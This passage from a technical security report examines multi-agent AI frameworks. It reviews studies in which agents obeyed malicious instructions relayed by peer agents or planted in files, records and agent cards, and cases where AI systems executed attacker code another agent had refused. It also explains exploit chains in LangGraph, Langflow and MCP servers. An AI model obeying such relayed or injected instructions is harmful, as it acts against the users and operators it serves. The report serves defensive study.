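| Several forgeries combined | Claude Code | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 |
| Several forgeries combined | Codex | 99 of 180 | 122 of 180 |
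| Formal correction notice | Claude Code | 31 of 180 | 128 of 180 |
| Formal correction notice | Codex | 172 of 180 | 180 of 180 |
| Correction notice without the two flaws | Claude Code | 175 of 180 | 173 of 180 |
| Correction notice without the two flaws | Codex | 180 of 180 | 180 of 180 |

When the coordinator delegated to a model as strong as itself, errors on the archivist's note fell to 0 of 180 in Claude Code and 1 of 180 in Codex. The errors therefore came from having a weaker model read the note, not from delegation alone.

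Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is about as safe as its weakest agent. They also say that strong coordinators almost never err when they read for themselves, but this holds only for some of the forgeries. Codex accepted most of the flawed correction notices without input from a weaker model, and both coordinators accepted nearly all the notices that had no visible flaw. Accepting the notices with no visible flaw was hardly a failure of reasoning, since nothing in those files showed that the notice was false. A reader with only the text can't do much better, so the shop needs a record of where a claim came from.

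The experiment also shows how a summary can lose that information. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgeries itself, it noted their missing provenance in all 180 runs. The cheaper model's report mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180. The warning helped when the report included it, but 21 of those 96 runs still ended in a wrong answer. The mail reader's summary also left the shop without this information.

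Simple precautions prevented most wrong answers in a smaller test. Without them, the system gave 15 wrong answers in 40 runs. Telling it that the files might be unreliable reduced this to 1, and requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced it to 3. Explicit instructions hidden in the files failed wherever the experimenters tried them. All these tests measured wrong answers, not unauthorized actions. In Claude Code, the experimenters had also removed the coordinator's file tools to force it to delegate, and a coordinator with those tools might have checked some of the reports.

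### Does a model obey a peer more readily than a user?

Researchers noticed early that agents are more easily persuaded by a request when another agent passes it on. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT with malicious files and web pages. These imitated error messages and presented running some code as the fix. The agent that read the message reported the error, and the coordinator asked another agent to apply the fix. Averaged across models, a malicious web page got the systems to run the attacker's code 45 to 64 percent of the time, whereas older injection techniques almost never worked. Some systems ran harmful code even after one of their agents had refused to. The researchers identified the attack as an instance of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

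In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues compared three ways of asking an agent to install a malicious program. They built their agents with LangChain and LangGraph and tested 18 models from July 2025 or earlier. Seventeen models ran the program when a user asked, fifteen when the instruction was hidden in a retrieved document, and all eighteen when another agent passed it on.

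Those totals exaggerate the difference, because a model counted as vulnerable if any one of its trials succeeded. Each model faced six versions of the attack in each setting. Across all models and versions, the program ran in about 74 percent of cases when the attack came from a user, 58 percent from a document and 81 percent from a peer. The difference was much larger in the most cautious models. Llama 4 refused every version from a user or a document but ran the program for four of the six from a peer. Claude 4 Sonnet ran it for one version from a user, one from a document and four from a peer. A few models obeyed the peer slightly less often than the user.

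The experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that models trust other agents more than people, because the wording changed along with the sender. The user's message and the document surrounded the command with urgent demands, which may have made the models more likely to refuse. The peer agent sent the second agent only the command. The second agent's system prompt also said that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so carrying out their requests was its stated job. To isolate trust in the sender, the experimenters would have to send the same text from a user and from an agent.

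The same study found that a narrow tool can protect the second agent. In a further test of three models, that agent had only a tool for checking a network connection. It took the network address from the request and ignored the harmful command attached to it. The attack worked again when the agent had a file-search tool that could also run commands.

Wang and Mannby held the text constant, though they tested whether agents believed a claim, not whether they obeyed a command. Coordinators accepted the same false report in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as the result of a sub-agent's tool call, and in 18 of 39 when it arrived as a message from a peer. Newer models resisted a peer's unsupported claims much better than older ones. In simulated conversations, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol never gave up a correct answer because a peer contradicted it, while gpt-4o-mini did so 34 percent of the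 time.

How a framework delivers a message may therefore affect how much the message influences the model. When LangChain uses subagents as tools, their reports arrive as tool results, the more persuasive channel, while AutoGen's group chat presents reports as messages. No experiment here compares the two frameworks on this point.

### Is AutoGen safer than CrewAI?

Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built the same seven-agent university information system in AutoGen and CrewAI. They tried 13 attacks with each of five models, or 65 cases per framework. The AutoGen system refused 52.3 percent of these cases and the CrewAI system refused 30.8 percent.

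They attribute the gap to architecture. An AutoGen agent must call a transfer function to hand over a task, which may give the model another chance to refuse. The next agent receives the whole conversation, so it may recognize an attack that a CrewAI coordinator's summary would conceal. AutoGen agents also make decisions separately, while a single deceived coordinator in CrewAI can misdirect all the other agents.

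All three explanations are conjectures, because no test changed only one of these features, for example by giving CrewAI's specialists the whole conversation. The prompts also differed between frameworks. The appendix presents them as identical, but its tables show the same wording for only two of the 13 attacks. In one of the other 11, the CrewAI prompt asked the coordinator to list its own tools, while the AutoGen prompt asked for another agent's tools.

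On the two attacks with identical wording, AutoGen again refused more often than CrewAI, but the difference was only two cases (five of ten against three of ten). The architectural explanation also doesn't fit all the evidence. CrewAI let through 14 more attacks than AutoGen, but summaries passed between agents can't explain four of them, which came from prompts that told CrewAI's coordinator not to delegate.

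The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret. Seven of the 13 attacks only asked the agents to reveal their roles, instructions or tools, which is much less serious than a false payment. An attack could also count as successful if the model tried to carry it out but an outside safeguard stopped it. Grok 2 sometimes invented a result instead of performing the requested action, and the researchers found such answers hard to classify. The study ran each case only once and used models that are now old, so it is weak evidence for choosing AutoGen over CrewAI.

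Sharing the whole conversation, as AutoGen's group chat does, may help agents recognize attacks, but it also exposes the payments agent to the stranger's email.

### An attacker inside the system

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) let an attacker intercept the messages to one agent in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. The attacker used a separate model to read each message and adjust the instructions sent to the victim as the conversation went on. With agents based mainly on GPT-4o, the attack succeeded more than 40 percent of the time in every setting and more than 70 percent in most. The attacker needs a way to alter messages in transit, so the result is most relevant to agents on separate machines, such as those in AutoGen's distributed runtime.

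In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker control of a whole agent and used a much newer model, gpt-6.1-sol. Their system had four agents and no coordinator. Each agent did part of a task and passed the rest to another, along with the user's request and the work completed so far. The clues needed for a correct answer were divided among the agents. Without an attacker, the system solved 91 percent of the tasks.

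An attack's success depended on how directly the malicious agent could control the answer. When it altered the list of completed work, 43 percent of the tasks that reached the agent failed. When it corrupted an intermediate result, 46 percent failed. Asking an honest agent to return a wrong answer worked 86 percent of the time. The honest agent sometimes noticed and answered correctly anyway.

A stronger model, gpt-6.1-sol, refused to reveal its system prompt to the malicious agent but disclosed up to 94 percent of the relevant past tasks in its memory. Its training probably covered requests for system prompts, whereas sharing earlier work with another agent looks like ordinary cooperation.

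The malicious agent received the task in 69 percent of the runs and rewrote the user's request, and every one of those runs ended in a wrong answer. The honest agents could reason well and still solve the wrong problem, because they had no other copy of the request to check against. The study did not measure how hard it is to take over an agent, but it isolates the loss of instruction integrity better than the other experiments.

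## Have deployed systems been broken through these gaps?

In 2026, attackers broke into deployed agent software through flaws that any web server or downloaded package might have. The best-documented cases from October 2025 to November 2026 include two groups of real attacks: break-ins at servers running Langflow, a tool for building agents, and poisoned releases of Microsoft Agent Framework that stole credentials. The cases include no confirmed theft or break-in in which one agent misled another. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, and have also found ways to run code through LangGraph's saved state.

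### From a saved checkpoint to running code

LangGraph stores each checkpoint as a string of bytes and later rebuilds Python objects from it, a step called deserialization. If the library will rebuild any kind of object, whoever controls the bytes can choose one that does damage.

Porat explains in *From SQLi to RCE* (2026) how this worked before LangGraph 1.0.10. One type of checkpoint record held the name of a Python module, the name of something inside it, and an argument. The loader imported the module, looked up the second name and called it with the argument. This suits harmless values such as decimal numbers, but the loader didn't check that the name referred to a data type. An attacker could name Python's operating-system module, its function for running system commands, and a command. LangGraph would then run the command while loading the checkpoint, before any model had read the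 state.

The attacker still had to supply the bytes, and Porat found a way to do this through the component that saves checkpoints to an SQLite database. A program can ask this component for a conversation's earlier checkpoints and filter them by details such as the user's name. The component pasted the filter's field names straight into its database query, so an attacker could use a field name containing a quotation mark to add commands to the query, which is known as SQL injection. Porat used this to add an invented row containing the malicious bytes to the query's results. LangGraph loaded the row as if it were a saved checkpoint, although nobody had written anything to the database.

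The shop would be exposed only if it hosted LangGraph itself, used this component, and let outsiders choose the filter's field names. LangChain's hosted service uses a different database and was not vulnerable.

LangChain's notice of March 2026, reproduced in GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), reports no known exploitation. It also reports no practical route to exploitation, because an attacker would need to alter stored checkpoints, which in most deployments "already implies a serious incident". Porat's attack didn't require altering stored checkpoints, but it relied on an SQL injection flaw that LangChain had fixed in December 2025. The two accounts therefore conflict only for systems without that fix.

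The March fix left developers to decide whether to block unapproved types. LangGraph 1.0.10 has a strict mode that rebuilds only types on an approved list, but the mode is off by default. Without it, LangGraph logs a warning about an unregistered type and rebuilds the object anyway.

Strict mode also checks types but not values, so, like a tool's argument schema, it would accept an approved amount that someone had changed from 40 to 4,000. To detect the change, the shop would need an integrity check, such as an HMAC tag on every checkpoint, computed with a key kept outside the database. The tag would also reveal Porat's invented row.

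### Other flaws in stored state

LangChain fixed several related flaws in the same months. Each has a CVE number, the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability.

| Disclosed or fixed | Identifier | Flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | CVE-2025-64439 | Loading a checkpoint in JSON format could run code | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
| December 2025 | CVE-2025-67644 | SQL injection through the SQLite checkpoint filter | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
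| December 2025 | CVE-2025-68664 | LangChain could mistake a user's data for its own saved objects | langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| February 2026 | CVE-2026-27022 | The same kind of injection in the component for Redis, another database | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |
| March 2026 | CVE-2026-28277 | Loading a checkpoint in msgpack format could run code | langgraph 1.0.10 |
| June 2026 | CVE-2026-48775 | Loading a checkpoint in JSON format could run code if someone had altered it | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |

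Unsafe loading came up three times in eight months. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) describes a fix that stopped LangGraph from rebuilding custom objects in one JSON mode, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) records another unsafe path through JSON the following June. The problem probably recurred because the original design treated the checkpoint store as trusted, and closing one path did not change that.

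The LangChain flaw of December 2025 resembles prompt injection, but an attacker can exploit it without manipulating a model. LangChain marks its own saved objects with the key "lc". According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the saving functions did not escape this key in ordinary data, so a user who supplied it could have that data loaded as a LangChain object. An attacker could use this to extract secrets, such as passwords in the program's environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a running program). *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, since the fix LangChain reads secrets from the environment during loading only if a developer enables it.

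Other flaws exposed data without letting attackers run code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-8709* (2025) describes an SQL injection in LangGraph's long-term store that let attackers read every document in it. A 2026 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Checkpoint-Sqlite package* describes a flaw in searches of namespaces, the labelled sections into which developers divide that store, often one per customer. LangGraph matched every section whose name began with the requested name, so a search limited to "customers.anna" could also return memories from "customers.annabel".

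None of these flaws has a confirmed victim. LangChain reported no known exploitation of the loading flaws of March and June 2026. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* (2025) found no attacks on the "lc" flaw, but that finding covers only the day of disclosure.

### Demonstrations of one agent misleading another

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described an attack on Now Assist, the agents in ServiceNow's business software. By default, ServiceNow put agents in a shared team where they could discover one another and pass work between them. AppOmni's researcher, using an account with few permissions, planted an instruction in a record. When a user with more permissions asked a harmless agent to process that record, the agent passed work to a more powerful one, which acted with that user's permissions. ServiceNow treated this behaviour as intended and clarified its documentation.

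AppOmni's demonstration followed the same pattern as the false refund, but in a commercial product. AppOmni did not report that anyone had used the method against a ServiceNow customer.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published another demonstration in late 2025. A financial assistant asked a remote agent for research in a session that lasted several messages. The remote agent slipped in extra instructions before giving its final answer. In one version the assistant disclosed its own instructions and conversation history, and in another it bought shares the user had not asked for. Unit 42 had built both agents, so this shows that the method can work but not that anyone has lost money to it.

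In a third case, a program could impersonate a person. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security tested Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, in July 2026. The assistant starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether the click was real. Any other extension in the browser could forge a click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's email. If the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, this happened silently. No second agent was involved, but like the payments agent, the assistant had no way to verify who had made the request.

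### Langflow: real attackers, ordinary flaws

IBM's Langflow lets people build agents by connecting components on a screen. Users often put it on the internet so that outsiders can chat with the agents. On 30 August 2026 attackers began to exploit CVE-2026-0768, a flaw in the part of the server that validates Python code for custom components. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026), the server ran text from requests as code, with full control of the system and without requiring a login.

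SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* dates the private report of the flaw to July 2025 and the public disclosure to January 2026, and lists every release up to 1.4.2 as affected. Langflow had reached version 1.11.5 by the time the attacks began. Within about a day, the security company VulnCheck had counted 360 attempts. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) quotes VulnCheck as saying that the attackers sought, among other things, access keys for OpenAI and Amazon and the Langflow server's secret key.

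Those attempts all reached decoys, which VulnCheck runs to watch attackers at work. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, lists twelve exploited Langflow flaws, eleven of them first reported as exploited in 2026, and counts more than 15,000 successful attacks through three of them. Those attacks also reached decoys, in this case working copies of Langflow that VulnCheck had set up. SecurityWeek repeats the number as attacks on "Langflow instances", which could be read as 15,000 victims.

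The decoys are still good evidence of what attackers do once inside. In May 2026, one attacker installed remote-control software and then ran a program that collected credentials for about 20 seconds. Another mined cryptocurrency, switched off the system's audit log and scanned for further targets. Reiter and colleagues do not describe either attacker giving instructions to an agent. An attacker who can run code on the server can read the agents' passwords directly, so they don't need to persuade a model to use them.

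The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* reports that attackers have also breached real Langflow servers through two other flaws, CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2025-34291. By late August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed six Langflow flaws as known to be exploited, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). The number of organizations that lost data is unknown. CrowdSec counted 275 internet addresses trying to exploit yet another flaw, but says it cannot confirm that any of the attempts worked.

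The Langflow flaw, present in versions before 1.7.1, was in the function that serves profile pictures. A request with an altered file path returned the key that Langflow uses to sign its login tokens. Anyone with that key could forge an administrator's token with a valid signature.

Authentication between agents would not have prevented these attacks, because the attackers never went through an agent. Several would have been prevented if the server itself had required authentication, and two of the twelve flaws on VulnCheck's list are classed as missing authentication. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports IBM's warning of 24 August about a flaw outside that list, in Langflow's public endpoint for messages from other agents. If the operator had published an agent there without requiring a login, an outsider could run code on the server. Verifying the sender would have kept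 strangers out, but the underlying error was again that the server ran text as code.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, reports that IBM disclosed four more flaws on 28 October, affecting Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Attackers can exploit two of them without an account. A third lets a user with few privileges get Langflow's built-in assistant to write and submit a component containing system commands, which makes the assistant a confused deputy. Only version 1.13.0 fixes the four flaws.

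### Two poisoned releases of Microsoft Agent Framework

On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded a malicious version of Microsoft Agent Framework, 1.26.1, to PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) gives the upload time as 20:35 UTC. Version 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later, and both were gone by about 21:30. Endor Labs reports in *agent-framework compromised* that it detected each version within three minutes of its release.

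Installing either version added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malicious code ran even if no program used the framework. It collected environment variables whose names contained words such as "SECRET" or "TOKEN", searched the files where developers keep credentials, and sent what it found to a public website for inspecting web requests. If the shop had installed the update that evening and kept the payment service's password in such a variable, the attacker would have had it before any agent received a message.

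The code also requested new access tokens from Microsoft's cloud using the identity of the machine it was running on, which would have made short-lived credentials less effective. An intruder can misuse a SPIFFE identity in the same way.

Read confirmed that the address to which the attacker sent the data was on the website's free tier and had captured at most 50 requests. One machine could send several requests, so there may have been fewer than 50 victims, but each request could contain working credentials for several systems.

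Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got in. Microsoft's public code contains no version 1.26.1, which suggests someone built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly. On 22 November, KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reported that Microsoft had still not explained the attack. The last safe version before the attack was 1.26.0.

### CrewAI's fallback sandbox

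In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors disclose flaws, published a notice on four CrewAI vulnerabilities. The most instructive was in the tool that runs agent-written code, which normally uses Docker to isolate the code from the rest of the machine. When Docker was unavailable, CrewAI fell back to a weaker sandbox that the code could escape. Another vulnerability was in a tool that read local files without checking their paths.

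An attacker could exploit these flaws by injecting a prompt into an agent that had the tools. Verifying which agent sent a request would not have strengthened the sandbox. The mistake is the same as in CrewAI's hooks, which let a tool run when the check itself fails. The notice described what an attacker could do but did not report an actual break-in.

### What the public record may miss

Attack counts overrepresent attacks that are easy to observe. VulnCheck and CrowdSec recognize an attack on Langflow by the form of the web request. A deceived payments agent sends an ordinary refund request with the correct password, so its request has no such distinguishing form. The shop might discover the loss weeks later and attribute it to fraud or a clerk's mistake. Unless its developers had recorded where the 4,000 euro figure came from, the logs would only show a coordinator instructing a payments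 agent, as they would for a legitimate refund.

Some cases would also never become advisories. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a product, but ServiceNow regarded the behaviour AppOmni exploited as intended. If a customer lost data that way, the public record might contain only a change to the documentation. Companies also have little reason to announce a loss nobody else has noticed.

Besides under-reporting, cases may also be missing because attackers have easier options. Misleading one agent through another takes some knowledge of the victim's system, and the result depends on how a model reacts. By contrast, running code on an unpatched Langflow server takes one web request, and Reiter and colleagues could still see hundreds of vulnerable servers on the internet in August 2026.

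## Do newer frameworks and agent protocols supply the missing checks?

The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, two widely used agent protocols, let a program verify which other program is calling it, but they can't determine whether the shop owes a customer 4,000 euros. They also make important protections optional, and scans of live servers show that many operators leave them out. The newer agent frameworks let developers attach a check on refunds, but developers still have to write it themselves.

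### Authorization in MCP

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of an agent's program that calls them. If the shop put its refund function on an MCP server, agents built with any framework that supports MCP could use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, up fourfold in 2026.

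The first version of MCP required no authentication from remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this gap to MCP's origins as a way to connect local tools. Revisions in 2025 added OAuth.

Authorization is still optional in the July 2026 revision, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out. A server that runs as a local child process of the agent's program should take its credentials from its environment instead. A remote server that supports authorization works like this:

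1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorization server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server and opens the user's browser there. The request names the MCP server it wants to use and includes the hash of a fresh secret.
3. The user signs in and approves, and the authorization server sends a code back to the client.
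4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also has to present the secret from step 2, so somebody who has only intercepted the code can't use it.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks the token each time.

Naming the server in step 2 binds the token to that server. Suppose the shop's agents also use a currency converter run by a stranger. If the payment server accepted any token from the same authorization server, the stranger could copy the token sent to the converter and use it to request refunds. MCP requires the payment server to reject a token issued for the converter.

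Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from forwarding a client's token to the services behind it. The server must get a separate token for each service. Clients must always request that a token be bound to the server it is meant for, but the binding works only when the authorization server supports it.

These are still bearer tokens, so the specification recommends short lifetimes to limit the harm if one leaks.

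### No record of delegation

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that an MCP deployment usually involves more than a user and an application, and that its trust relationships may cross several organizations. Each token covers only one of those relationships. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the authorization server establishes who is making the request and what access they were granted, while the MCP server checks the token and applies its own policy.

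The token therefore gives the payment server no information about what happened among the shop's agents. If all three use the same MCP client, the server can't determine which of them wrote the refund request. Because forwarding tokens is banned, a service behind the payment server receives a new token, which need not mention the original client. OAuth token exchange could carry a list of earlier actors, but the MCP revision doesn't build on that standard.

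Dantuluri and Sundi therefore find no record of delegation between agents and no narrowing of authority from one agent to the next. They judge that MCP partly protects against token theft but not against the other three threats they consider, which is still more protection than they found in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen.

MCP tokens carry scopes, which are labels for permitted kinds of action, and a server may decide which scope a request needs based on its arguments. The shop's server could require a "large refunds" scope for refunds above 500 euros. The client would then normally ask the user to approve the extra scope, which might expose the false refund.

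But a scope of this kind doesn't specify an order, an amount or a card. A client that requests a new scope also keeps the ones it requested before. After one genuine large refund, the new token would allow other large refunds until it expired. By contrast, each holder of a macaroon can only add restrictions to it.

OAuth also doesn't protect an agent from the server it connects to. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, notes that models treat a server's tool descriptions as trusted context. A hostile server can put instructions in those descriptions, and a valid token doesn't reveal them.

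### MCP servers on the public internet

Zhou and colleagues measured how many operators use these protections. They sent MCP's opening message to 28,715 candidate addresses from two security search engines and identified 7,973 live servers. In a random sample of 100, only one was not an MCP server.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
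| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who could reach the servers in the first row could call their tools. Most of the servers that the researchers examined more closely were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's customer database that its operator intended for internal use. It gave any visitor access to more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

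The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. The most common kind involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new client register itself with an authorization server. On some servers, an attacker could register a client with a return address the attacker controlled, then send a victim a link to the genuine sign-in page. If the victim approved, the code went to the attacker. The secret from step 2 doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the request and so knows the secret.

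Zhou and colleagues found registration flaws in 96.6 percent of the 119 servers, but this is a poor estimate for OAuth servers in general because they kept only servers that allow automatic registration. They also had to drop 316 servers with strict company access controls, which were probably among the better protected. To avoid touching real users' data, they did not complete the attacks that would have exposed it, so not all of the 325 flaws are demonstrated break-ins.

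The study also predates the July revision, which deprecates automatic registration and keeps it only for compatibility with older authorization servers. The preferred replacement identifies each client by a web address where the authorization server can look up the client's details, but this change helps only where operators adopt it.

Padilla, an independent researcher, scanned servers in July 2026 and reports that 91.8 percent of the 414 he tested lacked OAuth. This figure includes servers that require an API key instead, so it doesn't show how many lacked authentication altogether. In Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, 69.55 percent of servers lacked OAuth by the same standard. Padilla drew many of his servers from code-sharing sites and public directories of MCP tools, which may list more hobby projects.

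Padilla's other results are more worrying. Across 640 confirmed servers, he counted 687 tools that could run system commands and had no access controls. He also found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including SQL injection. Of the 464 servers he confirmed in one scan, 41.6 percent were gone three days later. He takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review, though some may have been short-lived experiments.

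### Signed agent cards in A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to other agents, including agents run by other companies. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports that Microsoft and Amazon have added A2A to their cloud products. If an outside company ran the shop's payments agent, the coordinator could use A2A to send that agent refund requests.

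The coordinator would first fetch the payments agent's card, a file that lists the agent's name, skills, web address and accepted ways to authenticate. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two known attacks on this step. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the web address, so that the shop's requests go to the attacker. An attacker can also hide a prompt injection in the card's descriptions, which may enter the coordinator model's context.

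A2A lets the publisher sign the card. Two copies of a card can differ in spacing or field order and still mean the same thing, so the publisher converts the card to a standard form and signs that with a private key. The client converts its copy the same way and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the web address.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed the card, but the client still has to find out whose key it is. The signature can include a web address for the signer's public keys, so an attacker could sign a card with a new key and link to a list containing that key. Ghumare explains that a client must decide separately whether to trust the organization behind the key. If the publisher wrote the injection in the descriptions, a signature also doesn't make them safe to read.

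Developers have to turn this protection on at both ends. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for AutoGen's fork AG2, lists signing a card and verifying one as separate options. If the payments company signs its card but the shop doesn't verify it, the signature doesn't protect the shop.

### No signature on A2A messages

The card's signature does not cover the messages that follow. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists no signature field for A2A messages, the separate parts of their content, or artifacts, which are the outputs of a task. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that A2A defines no integrity fields for any of the three.

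The role field only records whether a message went from client to server or from server to client, although it is supposed to identify the sender. A receiver can't use it to tell whether a message came from the coordinator, the mail reader, or someone in finance.

A2A relies on a secure connection instead. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires encryption in production and tells servers to authenticate every request, but leaves authorization rules to whoever builds the server. The payments company could therefore verify that a request came from the shop, and TLS would protect the request in transit. But another agent relaying the request could change the amount, and the payments agent would have no signature from the coordinator to check.

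Authorization in A2A can be broad. Google Cloud's A2A service, for example, requires a caller to have an OAuth scope and permission to run sessions before it can send a message. These requirements only control whether the caller may communicate with the agent, so they are the same for a 40-euro refund and a 4,000-euro refund.

Conversation identifiers are another weak point. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis called A2ABreak, which found that A2A leaves them unprotected. Ghumare advises developers to check the caller's rights on every request to read a task, because knowing the task's ID should not be enough to gain access. LangGraph leaves developers to make the same check for its thread IDs.

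### Asking for approval during a task

A2A lets an agent pause its task to ask for a credential or a person's approval, which could have stopped the false refund. If the agent's client is also an agent working for someone else, the client can pause its task too and pass the request to whoever it works for.

Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the approval must arrive through a separate channel. Finance could then approve a refund directly with the payments company, and no agent in between could alter the approval or read the credential. Pausing the task does not itself authorize anything, and an approval given during one pause should not carry over to later messages about the same task.

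The payments company would still have to decide which refunds need a pause. The A2A Protocol specification also lets a client satisfy the request itself. If the shop had given its coordinator the means to do that, the stranger's email could have led the coordinator to approve the 4,000 euros.

### Encryption between agents with SLIM

A2A and MCP messages may pass through gateways and relays. TLS protects each connection separately, so a relay that ends one connection and starts the next can read and change the messages it forwards. Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM), from the open-source project AGNTCY, can prevent this. It supports Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard for encrypted group conversations in which only the members hold the keys. Relays can then read a message's destination but not its content. A member removed from the group can't decrypt later messages.

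AGNTCY advertises "End-to-End Security by Design", but its current specification, *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026), makes end-to-end encryption optional. Without it, relays can read the messages. AGNTCY's short code samples for creating sessions turn it on explicitly. Its quick-start program authenticates with a shared secret and uses an unencrypted connection to a relay on the same machine. This setup is fine for a first trial, but developers often copy such examples. If all the shop's agents had the same secret, it would prove that a message came from one of them but not which one.

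SLIM gives each agent a name made up of an organization, a namespace, a service and an instance identifier. Muscariello and colleagues caution that the identifier does not prove identity. The software compares an agent's name with its verified identity only if identity binding is enabled in the deployment.

SLIM leaves authentication and authorization to the application. The mail reader would be a legitimate member of the shop's encrypted group, so its false report of an approval would reach the coordinator encrypted and unaltered.

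### Drafts at the IETF

The SLIM specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Drafts expire after six months unless renewed. The current SLIM draft, from November 2026, is informational and expires on 6 May 2027.

A2A's messages lack a signed envelope, and another draft, *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026), proposes an extension that would add one. The envelope contains the sender's identifier, the time, the content, the purpose for which the recipient may use the content and, optionally, an expiry time. The identifier contains the sender's public key, so a recipient can check the signature years later without contacting anyone. Recipients must also reject an envelope they have already received, which would stop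 an attacker from sending the same refund request twice.

Chapman acknowledges that a recipient who has decrypted a message can ignore its stated purpose, and that the draft neither connects an identifier to a real person or company nor sets rules about who may give which orders. The draft is an independent submission with experimental status, so the IETF has not endorsed it. It expires on 2 February 2027.

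Neither draft creates a record of delegation. A signed envelope would show that the shop's coordinator had claimed finance's approval, but not what it based that claim on. Chen and colleagues mention a separate proposal, HDP, in which agents sign each step of a delegation.

MCP also depends on unfinished specifications. Its July revision builds on OAuth 2.1, which it lists as an IETF draft, and its preferred way of registering clients comes from another draft.

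### Handoffs in the frameworks from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and Microsoft Agent Framework, as in AutoGen, the authority to pay comes from the payments agent's own tools, not from the handoff. Inside a program, all three identify an agent by a name or ID that the program assigns, which an outside service can't use to verify the agent's identity.

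In the 2025 releases of OpenAI's SDK, a model handed over a task by calling a tool named after the next agent. That agent took over the conversation and usually saw its history. Developers could attach "guardrails" to check an agent's input, but these ran only for the first agent in a run. If the shop had attached a fraud check to the payments agent's input, the check would not have run on the false refund, because the payments agent received the request through a handoff. A check inside the refund tool would still have run.

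In Google's 2025 ADK releases, an agent could by default transfer the conversation to its coordinator or to any other agent under the same coordinator. Unless a developer had turned such transfers off, the shop's mail reader could have passed the stranger's email to the payments agent. ADK let developers run their own function before each tool call, and that function could block the call by returning its own result.

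Microsoft's preview releases of the same year let developers mark a tool as requiring a person's approval, but unmarked tools ran without it. Microsoft also publishes the Agent Governance Toolkit, a separate open-source package that checks agents' actions against written policies before the actions run. A developer has to install it and write a policy that looks up what the shop owes.

### Identities from cloud providers

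Cloud providers began to offer identities for agents in 2025. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lists agents in the same directory as a company's employees and applications, so administrators can set access rules for the agents. Amazon's AgentCore Identity gives an agent a workload identity and stores the tokens the agent needs for other services. Google Cloud can issue SPIFFE identities to agents on its hosting platform.

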